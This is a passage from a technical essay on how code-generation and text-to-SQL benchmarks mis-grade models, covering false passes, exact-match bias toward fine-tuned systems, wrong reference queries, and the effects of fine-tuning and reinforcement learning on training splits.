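The score is too high below this level and too low above it. With $f$ = 10% and $r$ = 15%, for example, the errors cancel at 40%. A model that solves 10% of the tasks scores 17.5%, and one that solves 90% scores 77.5%. Strong models lose more to false rejections because most of their programs are correct. In practice, $f$ and $r$ also vary with the model. A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, as the EvalPlus results showed, which raises the level at which the errors cancel.

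The studies by Aggarwal and Hu and by Yu, Cao and colleagues allow a rough comparison of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected programs on Verified, though their groups of 30 leading entries only partly overlap. Aggarwal and Hu's entries solved about 372 of the 500 tasks on average. If 20% of those passes were false, as the SWE-ABS tests suggest, weak tests added about 74 tasks to the average entry's score. Loosening the strict tests would add at most 44. The average score of 74% would then be about six points too high. At these error rates, the two errors would cancel for a model that was right on about 78% of the tasks. If instead 11% of passes were false, a lower estimate that Wang and colleagues made from older agents, the two errors would be about equal for the average entry.

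These figures are uncertain in both directions. Some of the patches that SWE-ABS rejects may be correct, and nobody has run the stricter tests on the patches that passed the loosened ones. But the figures suggest that false rejections did not yet clearly outnumber false passes in the overall scores of the leading 2025 agents, even though OpenAI's audit found many false rejections among the remaining failures. Up to a third of those agents' failures may have been correct patches. The share would be higher for a model that solves nearly every task that has fair tests.

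Accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones both affect the ranking. The agent TRAE, using the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from first place to fifth when Yu, Cao and colleagues made the tests stricter. In Aggarwal and Hu's newer list, it rose from third to first when they made the tests looser.

On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 passed the tests for 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so false rejections can lower its score by at most 0.6 points. False passes could still raise it by much more. The engineers discarded 33 tasks with weak tests but added only one assertion to the tests for the rest. When Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, the agents' scores on those tasks fell by an average of 16.5 points.

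## Why can fine-tuned models look stronger when only references are available?

When a benchmark grades by exact match, an answer earns credit only if it is correct and also has the same form as the reference. If every reference solution is correct, the score is therefore a product:

$$\text{exact match} = a \times m$$

Here $a$ is the share of answers that are correct, and $m$ is the share of those correct answers that match the reference. Fine-tuning on the benchmark can raise $m$ without raising $a$, because the model learns from the training split which names, statement order and equivalent constructions the references tend to use.

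In an invented example, model A has not trained on the benchmark. It solves 80% of the problems, and half of its correct answers match the reference, so its exact-match score is 40%. Model B is fine-tuned. It solves only 65%, but 90% of its correct answers match, so it scores 58.5%. B leads by 18.5 points on exact match, although A solves more problems. A would have to match the reference in about 73% of its correct answers to draw level.

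BLEU and CodeBLEU scores can't be separated as neatly into these two factors because wrong answers earn partial credit, but the scores still rise when an answer's form is closer to the reference's. To measure the two factors separately, researchers must grade the same answers both by form and by result. They can do this in text-to-SQL, which involves turning English questions into database queries, because its main benchmarks include a working database along with each reference query.

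### Three ways to grade a database query

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. Spider (2018) is a text-to-SQL benchmark with 8,659 training questions, 1,034 development questions and 2,147 test questions. The three parts use different databases, so a model can't learn the test databases in training, though it can still learn how Spider's annotators write queries.

Suppose a question asks for the date of the latest transcript. One of Spider's reference queries sorts the dates and takes the top one:

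```sql
SELECT transcript_date FROM Transcripts
ORDER BY transcript_date DESC LIMIT 1;
```

A model might instead write:

```sql
SELECT MAX(transcript_date) FROM Transcripts;
```

Both return the same date. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, compare three ways of grading such an answer:

- Exact-set match, then Spider's official metric, splits both queries into clauses and compares each clause as a set. The order of conditions makes no difference, but the `MAX` query fails because it has no `ORDER BY` clause.
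- Execution accuracy runs both queries on the benchmark's database and compares the results.
- Test-suite accuracy runs both on many databases and requires the same result on all of them.

Besides rejecting correct queries, exact-set match could accept wrong ones. Spider's grading program did not check constants such as names and dates, and a bug made it ignore the conditions that link one table to another.

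Execution accuracy amounts to a single test case because it runs each query on only one database. If a question asks for the names of dogs under ten, a query that returns every dog's name passes whenever every dog in the database is under ten.

Zhong and colleagues used a kind of mutation testing to build their test suites. They made about 94 altered copies of each reference query, using small changes such as replacing `>=` with `>`, changing 34 to 33 or dropping a condition. They then generated up to 1,000 random databases, mixing in the constants from the query and values close to them. They kept a database only if an altered query returned a different result from the reference on it and had matched the reference on every database already kept. On Spider's own database, 5% of the altered queries gave the same result as the reference. The random databases reduced this to less than 1%, and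 most of the remaining queries turned out to be equivalent to the reference. The final suites average 42 databases per question.

They regraded 21 systems from the Spider leaderboard with these suites. On average, 6.5% of a system's answers passed on the single database but failed the test suite, rising to 11% on the hardest questions. Exact-set match wrongly rejected 2.6% of answers on average and 8.1% in the worst case. It scored one system about eight points below its true accuracy of 61% and ranked it below five less accurate systems. To check the suites, Zhong and colleagues read 100 answers that the suites had accepted and exact-set match had rejected, and all 100 were equivalent to the reference.

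False rejections were fairly rare in 2020, probably because entrants trained their systems on Spider, so most correct answers had the expected form. False rejections became more common with prompted models.

### The same answers, graded both ways

Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *DIN-SQL*, prompted GPT-4 to find the relevant tables and columns, classify the question's difficulty, write the query and check it for mistakes, all in separate steps. On Spider's test set, the system reached 85.3% execution accuracy, compared with 79.9% for the best earlier system, which was fine-tuned. But its exact-set match was 60%, compared with 74% for the best fine-tuned system. Pourreza and Rafiei attribute the low figure to style, noting that the same people often wrote the training and test queries. *Battle of the Large Language Models* (2023) leaves out exact match for this reason.

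Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024), in *ETM*, graded seven systems on the test set in both ways and analysed each metric's errors. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their error counts. The share of answers equivalent to the reference, which corresponds to $a$, is the exact-set match score minus the wrong answers it accepted plus the equivalent answers it rejected. The last column corresponds to $m$.

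| System | Use of Spider's training split | Execution | Exact-set match | Equivalent to reference | Share of equivalent answers that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSQL | Similar examples in the prompt | 85.3% | 65.5% | 70.5% | 88% |
| CodeS 7B | Fine-tuned | 83.0% | 73.7% | 73.0% | 95% |
| DAIL-SQL | Similar examples in the prompt | 82.2% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 95% |
| DIN-SQL | A few fixed examples in the prompt | 81.6% | 60.7% | 64.4% | 85% |
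| C3 | None | 79.5% | 43.9% | 58.6% | 70% |
| RESDSQL | Fine-tuned | 78.4% | 70.9% | 70.1% | 95% |
| RASAT with PICARD | Fine-tuned | 77.9% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 94% |

C3 prompts ChatGPT without worked examples. PICARD is a method that stops a model from generating invalid SQL.

All three fine-tuned systems beat all four prompted ones on exact-set match, but two of the fine-tuned systems take the bottom two places on execution accuracy. For example, RESDSQL leads C3 by 27 points on exact-set match but trails it by about one point on execution accuracy.

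The last two columns show that neither metric compares the two systems accurately. RESDSQL produced equivalent queries 11.5 points more often than C3, so more than half of its 27-point lead came from the form of the queries and the grading program's errors. Execution accuracy did not show RESDSQL's remaining advantage because a single database is a weak test, and a weaker one for prompted models. Ascoli and colleagues found that 23% of C3's answers passed the execution test without being equivalent to the reference, compared with 10% of RESDSQL's.

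DAIL-SQL shows that a model can pick up the expected form without fine-tuning. It searches the training split for questions like the one at hand and puts them in the prompt with their reference queries. Its equivalent answers matched the reference about as often as those of the fine-tuned systems. (Its error counts don't quite add up. A separate estimate in the same study puts its equivalent answers at 68%, which would lower the last column to 90%.)

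The strict standard of equivalence used here may itself favour fine-tuned models. Ascoli and colleagues accept two queries as equivalent only if the database's declared rules guarantee the same result. For instance, `COUNT(dog_id)` and `COUNT(*)` give the same number unless some dog has no ID, so they count as equivalent only if the database forbids missing IDs. GPT models tend to write the version with a column name. If no IDs are missing, that version gives the user the right number, but it may still fail under this standard. A model that has learned to write the annotators' version avoids this risk.

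Exact-set match works poorly on BIRD, a newer benchmark with larger and messier databases, because its grading program can't parse many of the queries. None of the five systems that Ascoli and colleagues tested scored above 9.1%, although the best reached 52.1% when graded by execution. Exact match is still used, and the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes it as one of the field's standard metrics while warning that no single metric is enough.

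### Habits or requirements?

Fine-tuning may also teach a model information it needs that the prompt leaves out. A company's analysts might always want customers' names rather than their ID numbers, or always count a refund as a negative sale. A model fine-tuned on thousands of their queries will learn these conventions, which are more than a matter of style.

*Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau, 2022) gives a rough idea of how much such conventions matter. It compares Codex, without fine-tuning, with a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter version of the open model T5 that used PICARD. On Spider's development set, the fine-tuned model scored 79.1% to Codex's 67.0% in execution accuracy, and 71.7% to 55.1% in test-suite accuracy. Its lead was larger on the stricter test-suite measure, even though neither measure considers the form of the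 query.

They then read 100 of Codex's valid queries that the test suites had rejected, and judged 31 of them acceptable. Some returned a useful extra column, such as years of work when asked to list conductors by experience. Others returned a name where the annotators preferred an ID, or handled ties differently when asked for the youngest singer, for example. If 31% of all such rejections were acceptable, Codex's score would rise by about 11 points, to 66%. Given the small sample, the increase could be from 8 to 15 points, which is still less than the 16.6-point gap. The fine-tuned model's score would probably also rise if its rejected queries were reviewed in the same way. So unstated conventions explained much of the difference in 2022, but the fine-tuned model was also better at the task.

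Whether a convention is a requirement depends on who will use the queries. The question about the youngest singer doesn't specify how to handle a tie. If this matters to the user, the fairest remedy is to state the rule in the prompt and grade both models again. If the prompted model then gets it right, its earlier mistake was due to missing information rather than a lack of ability.

Another way to distinguish them is to test the models on a dataset written with different conventions. Rajkumar and colleagues did this with two older benchmarks, GeoQuery and Scholar. With no examples from GeoQuery, Codex beat the T5 model trained on Spider. They suspect that Codex happened to treat ties the way GeoQuery does, while T5 had learned Spider's convention. On Scholar, T5 did better without examples, but Codex overtook it when both were given the same five or ten examples, Codex in its prompt and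 T5 through further training.

Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Align with My Task?*, studied this more systematically. They removed the names and constants from each query to leave its structure, and counted the sequences of up to 15 tokens in what remained. For two sets of queries in which sequence $i$ has frequencies $P(i)$ and $Q(i)$, they define the alignment as

$$A = e^{-D/c}, \qquad D = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

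$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and $c$ is a constant that sets the scale. An alignment of 1 means the structures are equally common in both sets.

Fine-tuning on BIRD moved models towards BIRD's query structures and often away from those of other datasets. For the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, alignment with BIRD rose from 0.49 to 0.63, while alignment with Gretel, a large synthetic dataset, fell from 0.68 to 0.46.

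These shifts affected correctness as well as form. Rafiei and colleagues divided the training data's alignment with the target dataset by the alignment of the model's own answers before training. Fine-tuning usually raised execution accuracy when this ratio was above 1, but raised it little or lowered it when the ratio was below 1. The correlation was 0.62 for CodeLlama models and 0.54 for Qwen2 models, so the ratio is a useful guide but leaves much unexplained.

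Some of the losses came from models following patterns in their training data instead of the question. After training on BIRD, models that had previously answered certain Gretel questions correctly began to return a single total for all customers when the question asked for a total per customer. Single totals were more common in BIRD, so the same pattern would often have helped there. Even execution accuracy could not have shown whether a correct answer on BIRD came from understanding the question or from guessing based on what BIRD's annotators usually ask.

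Newer models had less to learn from fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Coder already produced structures close to those of all three datasets in the study, and its execution accuracy changed by less than 1% after fine-tuning. If this holds for later models, the advantage in form that fine-tuned systems had in 2023 has probably shrunk for SQL. It may persist on benchmarks with more unusual conventions.

### Java methods and code repairs

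CONCODE's conventions are very unusual, and a model that hasn't seen the training split is unlikely to use its standardised names for methods and variables. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* shows how much this affects the scores by starting with a simple request for a Java method and adding instructions in stages. The last row gives the published scores of CodeT5, a model fine-tuned on CONCODE.

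| Model and prompt | BLEU | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, task description only | 5.6 | 28.1 |
| With the surrounding class and formatting rules | 14.1 | 39.9 |
| With method names and exception handling taken from the reference | 21.6 | 48.7 |
| With a request for concise code | 26.9 | 50.2 |
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 41.5 | 44.1 |

Under the formatting rules, ChatGPT had to remove comments, call the method "function" and name its local variables `loc0`, `loc1` and so on. In a trial on 100 training examples, these rules alone raised CodeBLEU from 25.1 to 36.0, although they don't make the methods work better.

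In the final comparison, CodeT5 leads ChatGPT by almost 15 points on BLEU, but ChatGPT leads by 6 points on CodeBLEU. The researchers conclude from CodeBLEU that a well-prompted ChatGPT outperforms the fine-tuned models. This comparison is unfair because the best ChatGPT prompts specified which methods the reference solution calls and whether it handles exceptions. CodeT5 wasn't given this information, and a user's assistant wouldn't have it in practice either.

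Even with those hints, only 31 of 100 sampled answers did the same thing as the reference, according to a vote by three of the researchers. Many descriptions were too vague to determine the answer. One is a request for the namespace used to encode and decode certain messages, and the reference just returns a variable called `namespaceURI`. A model trained on 100,000 such pairs could learn that a comment of this kind usually belongs to a one-line method. That is knowledge about CONCODE, but it is of little use to someone who wants a program written from a clear request. The researchers didn't check CodeT5's answers for equivalence, so the study doesn't show which model was right more often.

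ChatGPT also translated methods from C# to Java, a task in which the C# code specifies exactly what the Java code should do. Its translations did the same thing as the reference in 59 of 100 samples, nearly twice as many as before, yet the CodeBLEU score was slightly lower, at 48.8.

A similar mismatch is possible on CoNaLa, the set of short Python snippets. Evtikhiev and Sokolov found that when two models' scores differ by less than five points, none of the metrics they tested reliably shows which model programmers would prefer. A model that had learned the dataset's form could therefore match a prompted model on BLEU while giving less useful answers.

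In *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering*, Paul, Hossain and colleagues (2023) directly measured part of the effect of form on code repair, where the task is to revise Java code to follow a reviewer's comment. They compared a fine-tuned CodeT5 with GPT-3.5, prompted without examples, on two datasets. They graded GPT-3.5's answers by exact match before and after removing explanations, headings, extra spaces and code-block markers. Two developers also judged whether a sample of the repairs did what the reviewer had asked, and the table gives each developer's figures.

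| | Tufano dataset: exact match | Tufano dataset: judged to satisfy the reviewer | Review4Repair: exact match | Review4Repair: judged to satisfy the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, as generated | 17.9% | | 6.9% | |
| GPT-3.5, cleaned up | 31.7% | 58%, 54% | 22.1% | 38%, 39% |
| CodeT5, fine-tuned | 33.3% | 57%, 49% | 29.8% | 53%, 49% |

On the Tufano dataset, cleaning up the answers reduced CodeT5's lead from 15 points to less than 2, so nearly all of the original gap had come from how the answers were presented. The developers slightly preferred GPT-3.5's repairs. On Review4Repair, cleanup reduced the lead from 23 points to 8, and both developers still preferred CodeT5 by at least 9 points, so fine-tuning had improved the repairs themselves.

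It is less clear what CodeT5 learned from fine-tuning. The developers noted that many comments in Review4Repair were vague, such as "nice", or referred to earlier comments that the model couldn't see. CodeT5 had seen more than 53,000 examples of what programmers changed after such comments, so it may simply have become better at guessing the usual change. That could be helpful in the same projects but would be little evidence of its ability to follow a clear instruction.

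A model could also score well on exact match without fine-tuning. An OpenAI model designed for editing code reached 40.7% on the Tufano dataset without any examples or clean-up, beating the fine-tuned CodeT5. Its output was already in the right format because it returned only the edited code. Paul and colleagues caution that both OpenAI models may have seen the Tufano dataset during training.

### When the reference query is wrong

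The product of $a$ and $m$ assumes that the references are correct. Running the queries doesn't correct for a wrong reference, because text-to-SQL benchmarks get the expected result by running the reference query. Zhong and colleagues found a Spider reference that selects cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000. No number satisfies that condition, so the expected result is empty, and a model that puts the limits in the right order fails if any city has a population in that range.

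If a share $w$ of the references is wrong, the execution score becomes

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,a + w\,e,$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy on questions with correct references, and $e$ is how often it produces the same wrong result as the annotator. Fine-tuning can raise $e$ if the annotators made the same mistakes in the training split. Suppose, again as an invented example, that 20% of the references are wrong. A prompted model with $a$ = 80% and $e$ = 10% scores 66%. A fine-tuned model with $a$ = 75% and $e$ = 50% scores 70%.

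Well over 20% of questions in current benchmarks appear to be faulty. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. An AI agent flagged suspicious questions, and SQL experts then checked them. The Spider 2.0-Snow figure is for the August 2025 version, and the benchmark's maintainers updated the reference queries that October.

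Not all of these errors make the reference query wrong. About 30% of the faulty Mini-Dev questions were ambiguous, sometimes in addition to other errors. But many references return the wrong data. One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its reference uses a column that also includes kindergarten. A Spider 2.0-Snow query searches the wrong part of the world because the annotator swapped latitude and longitude.

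To see how such errors affect the leaderboard, the researchers took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that needed it. They changed the reference query in 41 cases and the question in 19. In 6 cases they added data to the database because a wrong query would otherwise have given the right result. They then ran 16 systems on both versions.

The corrections to the 100 questions moved the systems by five places on average. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The rank correlation between the results before and after the corrections was only 0.32. By comparison, the ranking on the uncorrected questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, which suggests that 100 questions are enough for a fairly stable ranking.

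The fine-tuned model CodeS-15B had the largest relative loss, falling from 56% to 52%. CodeS lost credit on three of the questions where Jin and Zhu had corrected only the reference query. On two of these, it had made the same mistake as the annotator, leaving out `DISTINCT` and so counting duplicates. CHESS had included `DISTINCT` on both and had been marked wrong for it before the correction.

Two questions are very little evidence that fine-tuned models learn annotators' mistakes. The difference was larger on questions where Jin and Zhu had corrected both the query and the wording or background information. CHESS gained credit on 14 of these and lost it on 2, while CodeS gained on 3 and lost on 10. CodeS may have learned to guess what BIRD's annotators meant by unclear questions, and kept guessing after the questions became clear. The study didn't test this explanation. Doing so would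 require evaluating the same model on both versions of the questions, before and after fine-tuning.

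## What does fine-tuning on a benchmark's training split do to a comparison?

Fine-tuning can change a ranking even when a benchmark grades answers by running them. Early results on APPS, a set of problems from coding websites, mix models that trained on its training split with models that did not. The first three rows of the table come from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the Codex scores come from Chen and colleagues. Each model had one attempt per problem.

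| Model (2021) | Training on APPS | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | Fine-tuned | 1.00% | 0.33% | 0.00% | 0.40% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Fine-tuned | 3.90% | 0.57% | 0.00% | 1.12% |
| GPT-3 175B | None; two worked examples in the prompt | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.06% |
| Codex 12B | None; one formatting example in the prompt | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% | 0.92% |

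GPT-3 solved 3 of the 5,000 test problems, while the small GPT-2, with less than a thousandth of the parameters, solved 20. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the training, a researcher needs results for each model being compared, with and without fine-tuning. For GPT-3 and GPT-Neo, the table has only GPT-3's result without fine-tuning and GPT-Neo's result with it. It shows that fine-tuned GPT-Neo did better on APPS than prompted GPT-3, but not which model was better at programming beforehand or which would have been better after the same training. Some of GPT-Neo's lead could also come from its original training data, which included code from GitHub.

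Chen and colleagues describe Codex as comparable to the fine-tuned GPT-Neo, which is true of the introductory problems, but GPT-Neo solved four times as many interview problems. It solved only 17 of those, however, and some may be among the nine false passes that Hendrycks and colleagues found by hand. The decoding methods also differed. GPT-Neo used beam search, which extends the five most likely partial programs in parallel. Codex sampled at a temperature of 0.6, a compromise between the best temperatures for one attempt and for a thousand.

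With a thousand attempts per problem, fine-tuned models seem to have a much larger advantage on hard problems than on easy ones. *CodeRL* (Le and colleagues, 2022) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters matched Codex on introductory problems, at 25.0%, and solved 9.3% of the interview problems to Codex's 3.7%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning significantly improves performance on challenging tasks. False passes may explain part of this advantage, because they accumulate over many attempts and a fine-tuned model has learned what form a guess should take. At a thousand attempts, GPT-Neo solved a larger share of the competition problems (11.4%) than of the easier interview problems (9.8%), which would be odd if all its passes were genuine.

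A few models have been tested both with and without fine-tuning. *Dr. Boot* (Van der Vleuten, 2023), a thesis on training models to repair their own code, quotes earlier results for InCoder, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored 0.00% on APPS without fine-tuning and 0.66% with it. Small fine-tuned models led large prompted ones only briefly. In the same set of results, a later version of GPT-3 scored 7.48% without fine-tuning, about ten times the score of a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters.

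### Form, familiarity and skill

Fine-tuning can raise a score by teaching a model the form in which the grader expects answers, by making it familiar with a kind of problem, or by teaching it to do something it could not do before. Form is the easiest of these to measure, because a grading program can record which answers it was unable to run. If $u$ is the share of answers in a usable form, and $s$ is the share of usable answers that pass the tests, then

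$$\text{score} = u \times s.$$

About 59% of GPT-3's answers to introductory APPS problems had syntax errors, such as missing indentation after an `if`, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's. SWE-bench answers must also be in the right form, because the grading program can't apply a badly formed patch to the code.

This was one reason Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, fine-tuned the open model CodeLlama for their benchmark. Without this training, CodeLlama typically produced placeholders or unrelated code. They trained it on 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 Python projects, none of them among the benchmark's 12, and called the result SWE-Llama. The last column of the next table is calculated from the other two.

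| Model and benchmark | Usable answers | Score | Passes among usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, APPS introductory | 41% | 0.20% | 0.5% |
| GPT-Neo, APPS introductory (fine-tuned) | 97% | 3.90% | 4.0% |
| Claude 2, SWE-bench | 43.1% | 1.97% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-bench | 26.9% | 1.31% | 4.9% |
| SWE-Llama 13B, SWE-bench (fine-tuned) | 53.6% | 0.70% | 1.3% |

Syntax explains only a small part of GPT-Neo's lead on APPS. If GPT-3 had made as few syntax errors, and its additional syntactically valid programs had been correct as often as the others, it would have solved about five of the 1,000 introductory problems instead of two, while GPT-Neo solved 39. On SWE-bench, the fine-tuned SWE-Llama wrote usable patches more often than Claude 2 or GPT-4 Turbo, but its usable patches were less than a third as likely as theirs to resolve the issue.

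Fine-tuning also made SWE-Llama depend on one kind of input. Its training prompts contained exactly the files that the developers had edited. When the test prompts did too, SWE-Llama resolved 91 tasks (4.0%) and Claude 2 resolved 110 (4.8%). When a search program instead picked the files by matching words in the issue, as in the table, SWE-Llama's score fell by more than 80% and Claude 2's by about 60%. Jimenez and colleagues suspect that SWE-Llama had learned to edit every file it was given. Any fine-tuned model could have the same weakness if its test prompts differ from its training prompts.

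Claude 2 and SWE-Llama also differed in which tasks they solved, which the totals don't show. With the developers' files in the prompt, Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama solved.

### One model before and after training

Austin and colleagues tested the same models with and without fine-tuning. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, fine-tuning on the 374 training examples raised the share of problems solved within 80 attempts by about 10 percentage points at most model sizes. Learning the answer format probably explains little of this gain, because the few-shot prompts already contained solved problems in the right format. The 100 small updates also seem unlikely to have taught the models much new programming.

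A likelier explanation is that the models could solve more problems than they did with the few-shot prompts. The largest model solved different problems depending on the examples in its prompt, and one set of examples led it to solve 19 problems that it failed with the best set. When Austin and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the model solved it with any of the sets, the score rose from 59.6% to 66.4% without any training, although part of that rise came from the extra attempts. With poor sets, the model often wrote long, repetitive answers that exceeded the length limit, or programs that mentioned a data structure from one of the examples.

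Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned the largest model to predict the output of programs instead of writing them, and it then solved slightly more of the program-writing problems than the version fine-tuned on program writing. The 8-billion-parameter model gained nothing from this training, so the result may not be general.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect on MathQA-Python, a set of mathematical word problems with 19,209 training examples. In one problem, two people 15 km apart start walking towards each other at 4pm, at 2 and 3 km per hour, and the model must write a program that computes when they meet. The solutions are short chains of arithmetic. Austin and colleagues also kept a version in the dataset's original notation, a small special-purpose language in which the solution to the walking problem is `add(n1,n2) | divide(n3,#0) | add(n0,#1)`.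 The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved with at least one of its samples.

| Parameters | Python, few-shot | Python, fine-tuned | Special notation, few-shot | Special notation, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 12.5% | 74.7% | 16.5% | 79.0% |
| 68 billion | 22.3% | 79.5% | 16.8% | 82.8% |
| 137 billion | 33.4% | 81.2% | 16.7% | 83.8% |

The paper's introduction compares a few-shot score of 33.4% with a fine-tuned score of 83.8%, but these scores are for different notations. In Python, the largest model scored 33.4% with few-shot prompting and 81.2% after fine-tuning.

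Comparing the two notations helps separate the causes. For the largest model, the few-shot score was 17 points lower in the special notation than in Python on the same problems. Fine-tuning removed this gap, so 17 points of the gain in the special notation came from learning to write it. But the model already knew Python and still gained 48 points in it. Some of that gain could be skill at turning a story into arithmetic, and some could be familiarity, since word problems about speeds, mixtures and percentages follow a limited number of patterns, and a model can learn which chain of operations goes with each. The test split can't separate these explanations, because its problems follow the same patterns as those in the training split.

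The table also shows that fine-tuning can narrow the gap between models. In Python, the largest model led the smallest by 21 points before fine-tuning and by only 6.5 points afterwards. After fine-tuning, the smallest model scored more than twice as high as the largest model did with prompting alone.

### Training on one benchmark, testing on another

Researchers can check for familiarity by testing the fine-tuned model on a different benchmark. For example, Le and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter version of CodeT5, an open model, fine-tuned it on APPS, and then tested it on MBPP. They call the MBPP test a zero-shot evaluation.

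| Training of CodeT5 | MBPP problems solved within 80 attempts |
|---|---|
| MBPP's own training split | 46.8% |
| APPS training split | 60.2% |
| APPS training split, with their reinforcement learning method | 63.0% |

Training on APPS helped more than training on MBPP itself, probably because APPS has 5,000 training problems with many solutions each, while MBPP has 374 with one solution each. Almost all of the advantage came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the new method added less than three points.

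The result is zero-shot in the sense that CodeT5 had not trained on MBPP. But it had been trained to write Python programs from problem statements, so its score is weak evidence of what it could do without that training. Le and colleagues emphasise that CodeT5's 63.0% beats the 61.4% of Austin and colleagues' 137-billion-parameter model, which they list as fine-tuned. The 61.4% is less than two points above that model's few-shot score of 59.6%, so either the model gained much less from fine-tuning than most sizes did, or the 61.4% is also a few-shot score. Le and colleagues used a temperature of 1.2 for CodeT5 because it worked best, while Austin and colleagues used 0.5.

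The APPS training data might also have contained MBPP's solutions. To check, Le and colleagues removed comments, standardised the spacing and counted how many lines of each MBPP solution also appeared in the APPS training set. They ignored lines that occurred more than twice in MBPP, such as common `return` statements. More than half of the 974 solutions shared no lines with APPS, and none shared more than two consecutive lines. But 12.6% of the solutions had more than half of their lines in APPS.

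If overlapping problems are equally common in the test split, they make up about 63 of its 500 problems. Even if the model fine-tuned on APPS solved all 63 only because of the overlap, it would still have solved 47.6% of the test split without them, slightly more than the model trained on MBPP. The transfer therefore seems real. However, the check misses shared problems whose solutions use different variable names.

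How a model learns from APPS may affect how much carries over to other benchmarks. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also fine-tunes CodeT5 on APPS, and reports 68.2% on MBPP. It argues that Le and colleagues' method encourages the model to memorise APPS by continuing to train it to reproduce the reference solutions token by token. The newer method instead penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. This explanation is plausible, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

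Chen and colleagues gathered training problems in HumanEval's format. They took about 10,000 from contest and interview websites and made another 40,000 by running the tests of open-source projects and recording each function's inputs and outputs. They then had Codex attempt each problem 100 times and discarded those it never solved, since these might be ambiguous or too hard. The model they trained on the rest, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt, compared with 28.8% for Codex.

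The largest Codex had already solved each problem in the final training set at least once, so fine-tuning may have made its existing abilities more reliable instead of adding new ones. The scores are consistent with this, since they rose 8.9 points with one attempt but only about 5 points with a hundred. For smaller models, the gain was often larger with a hundred attempts, perhaps because many of the problems were new to them. In either case, Codex-S had been trained on HumanEval's task but not on its problems. Comparing it with a model that lacked such training would have the same difficulty as comparing GPT-Neo with GPT-3.

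### Reinforcement learning on training splits

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce reference solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs, a grader runs them on the training problems' test cases, and the training makes successful programs more likely. Le and colleagues compare each sampled program $W$ with a baseline program $W_0$, which the model writes by always choosing the likeliest token. In its basic form, the update to the model's weights is proportional to

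$$\bigl(r(W) - r(W_0)\bigr)\sum_t \nabla \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, D).$$

Here $D$ is the problem description, $w_t$ is the program's $t$-th token, and $r$ is a reward that depends on whether the program fails to compile, crashes, fails a test or passes all the tests. Each term in the sum is the direction that would make one token more likely. The update makes the sampled program's tokens more likely if the program does better than the baseline and less likely if it does worse. The full method also weights each term by a second model's estimate of how much that token contributed to the outcome.

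Combined with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised CodeT5's score on the APPS test split from 2.00% to 2.20%, or about ten more problems out of 5,000. The improvement was small on both APPS, the benchmark used for training, and MBPP.

Reinforcement learning on contest problems has since become common. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes general-purpose models whose reinforcement learning for code uses collections that include APPS and TACO, another set of programming problems with tests. Its developers removed problems that a small model always solved and those that a strong model never solved, leaving 9,800. *DRIVE* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on contest problems raised its model's scores on several sets of newer problems by 7.7 to 10.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. These comparisons are useful because they test the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

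The quality of the training tests also matters. *CodeContests-O* (2026) trains copies of one fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on different versions of the CodeContests data. The model scored 27.1% on LiveCodeBench after training with the original tests, 29.6% with the best version of CodeContests+, and 34.6% with the study's own improved tests. In reinforcement learning, a wrong program that passes weak tests earns a reward, so training reinforces the mistake. Two models could therefore train on the same problems for the same time and improve by different amounts because their tests differed. In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning on contest code left the model behind its general-purpose chat version, and it moved ahead only after reinforcement learning with the better tests.

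Some of the gains on contest problems may not come from training on code. The Nemotron-Cascade developers trained their three models on mathematics before code, and the mathematics training alone changed the models' LiveCodeBench scores by +2.2, +0.4 and −0.1 points. These changes are small, but they show why a coding benchmark gain from training on code should be compared with the gain from training on something else.

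*MAS-OPD* (2026), a study of systems in which several models work together, trains on the 13,328 problems in the CodeContests training split. It evaluates on that benchmark's test split, on APPS and on LiveCodeBench, so its tests vary in how closely they resemble the training data. The CodeContests test split has only 165 problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The other two benchmarks provide more problems, and different ones. But all three consist largely of self-contained exercises, many from the same contest sites, so good results on them would not show that a model can repair a large project.

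### Agents trained on tasks like SWE-bench's

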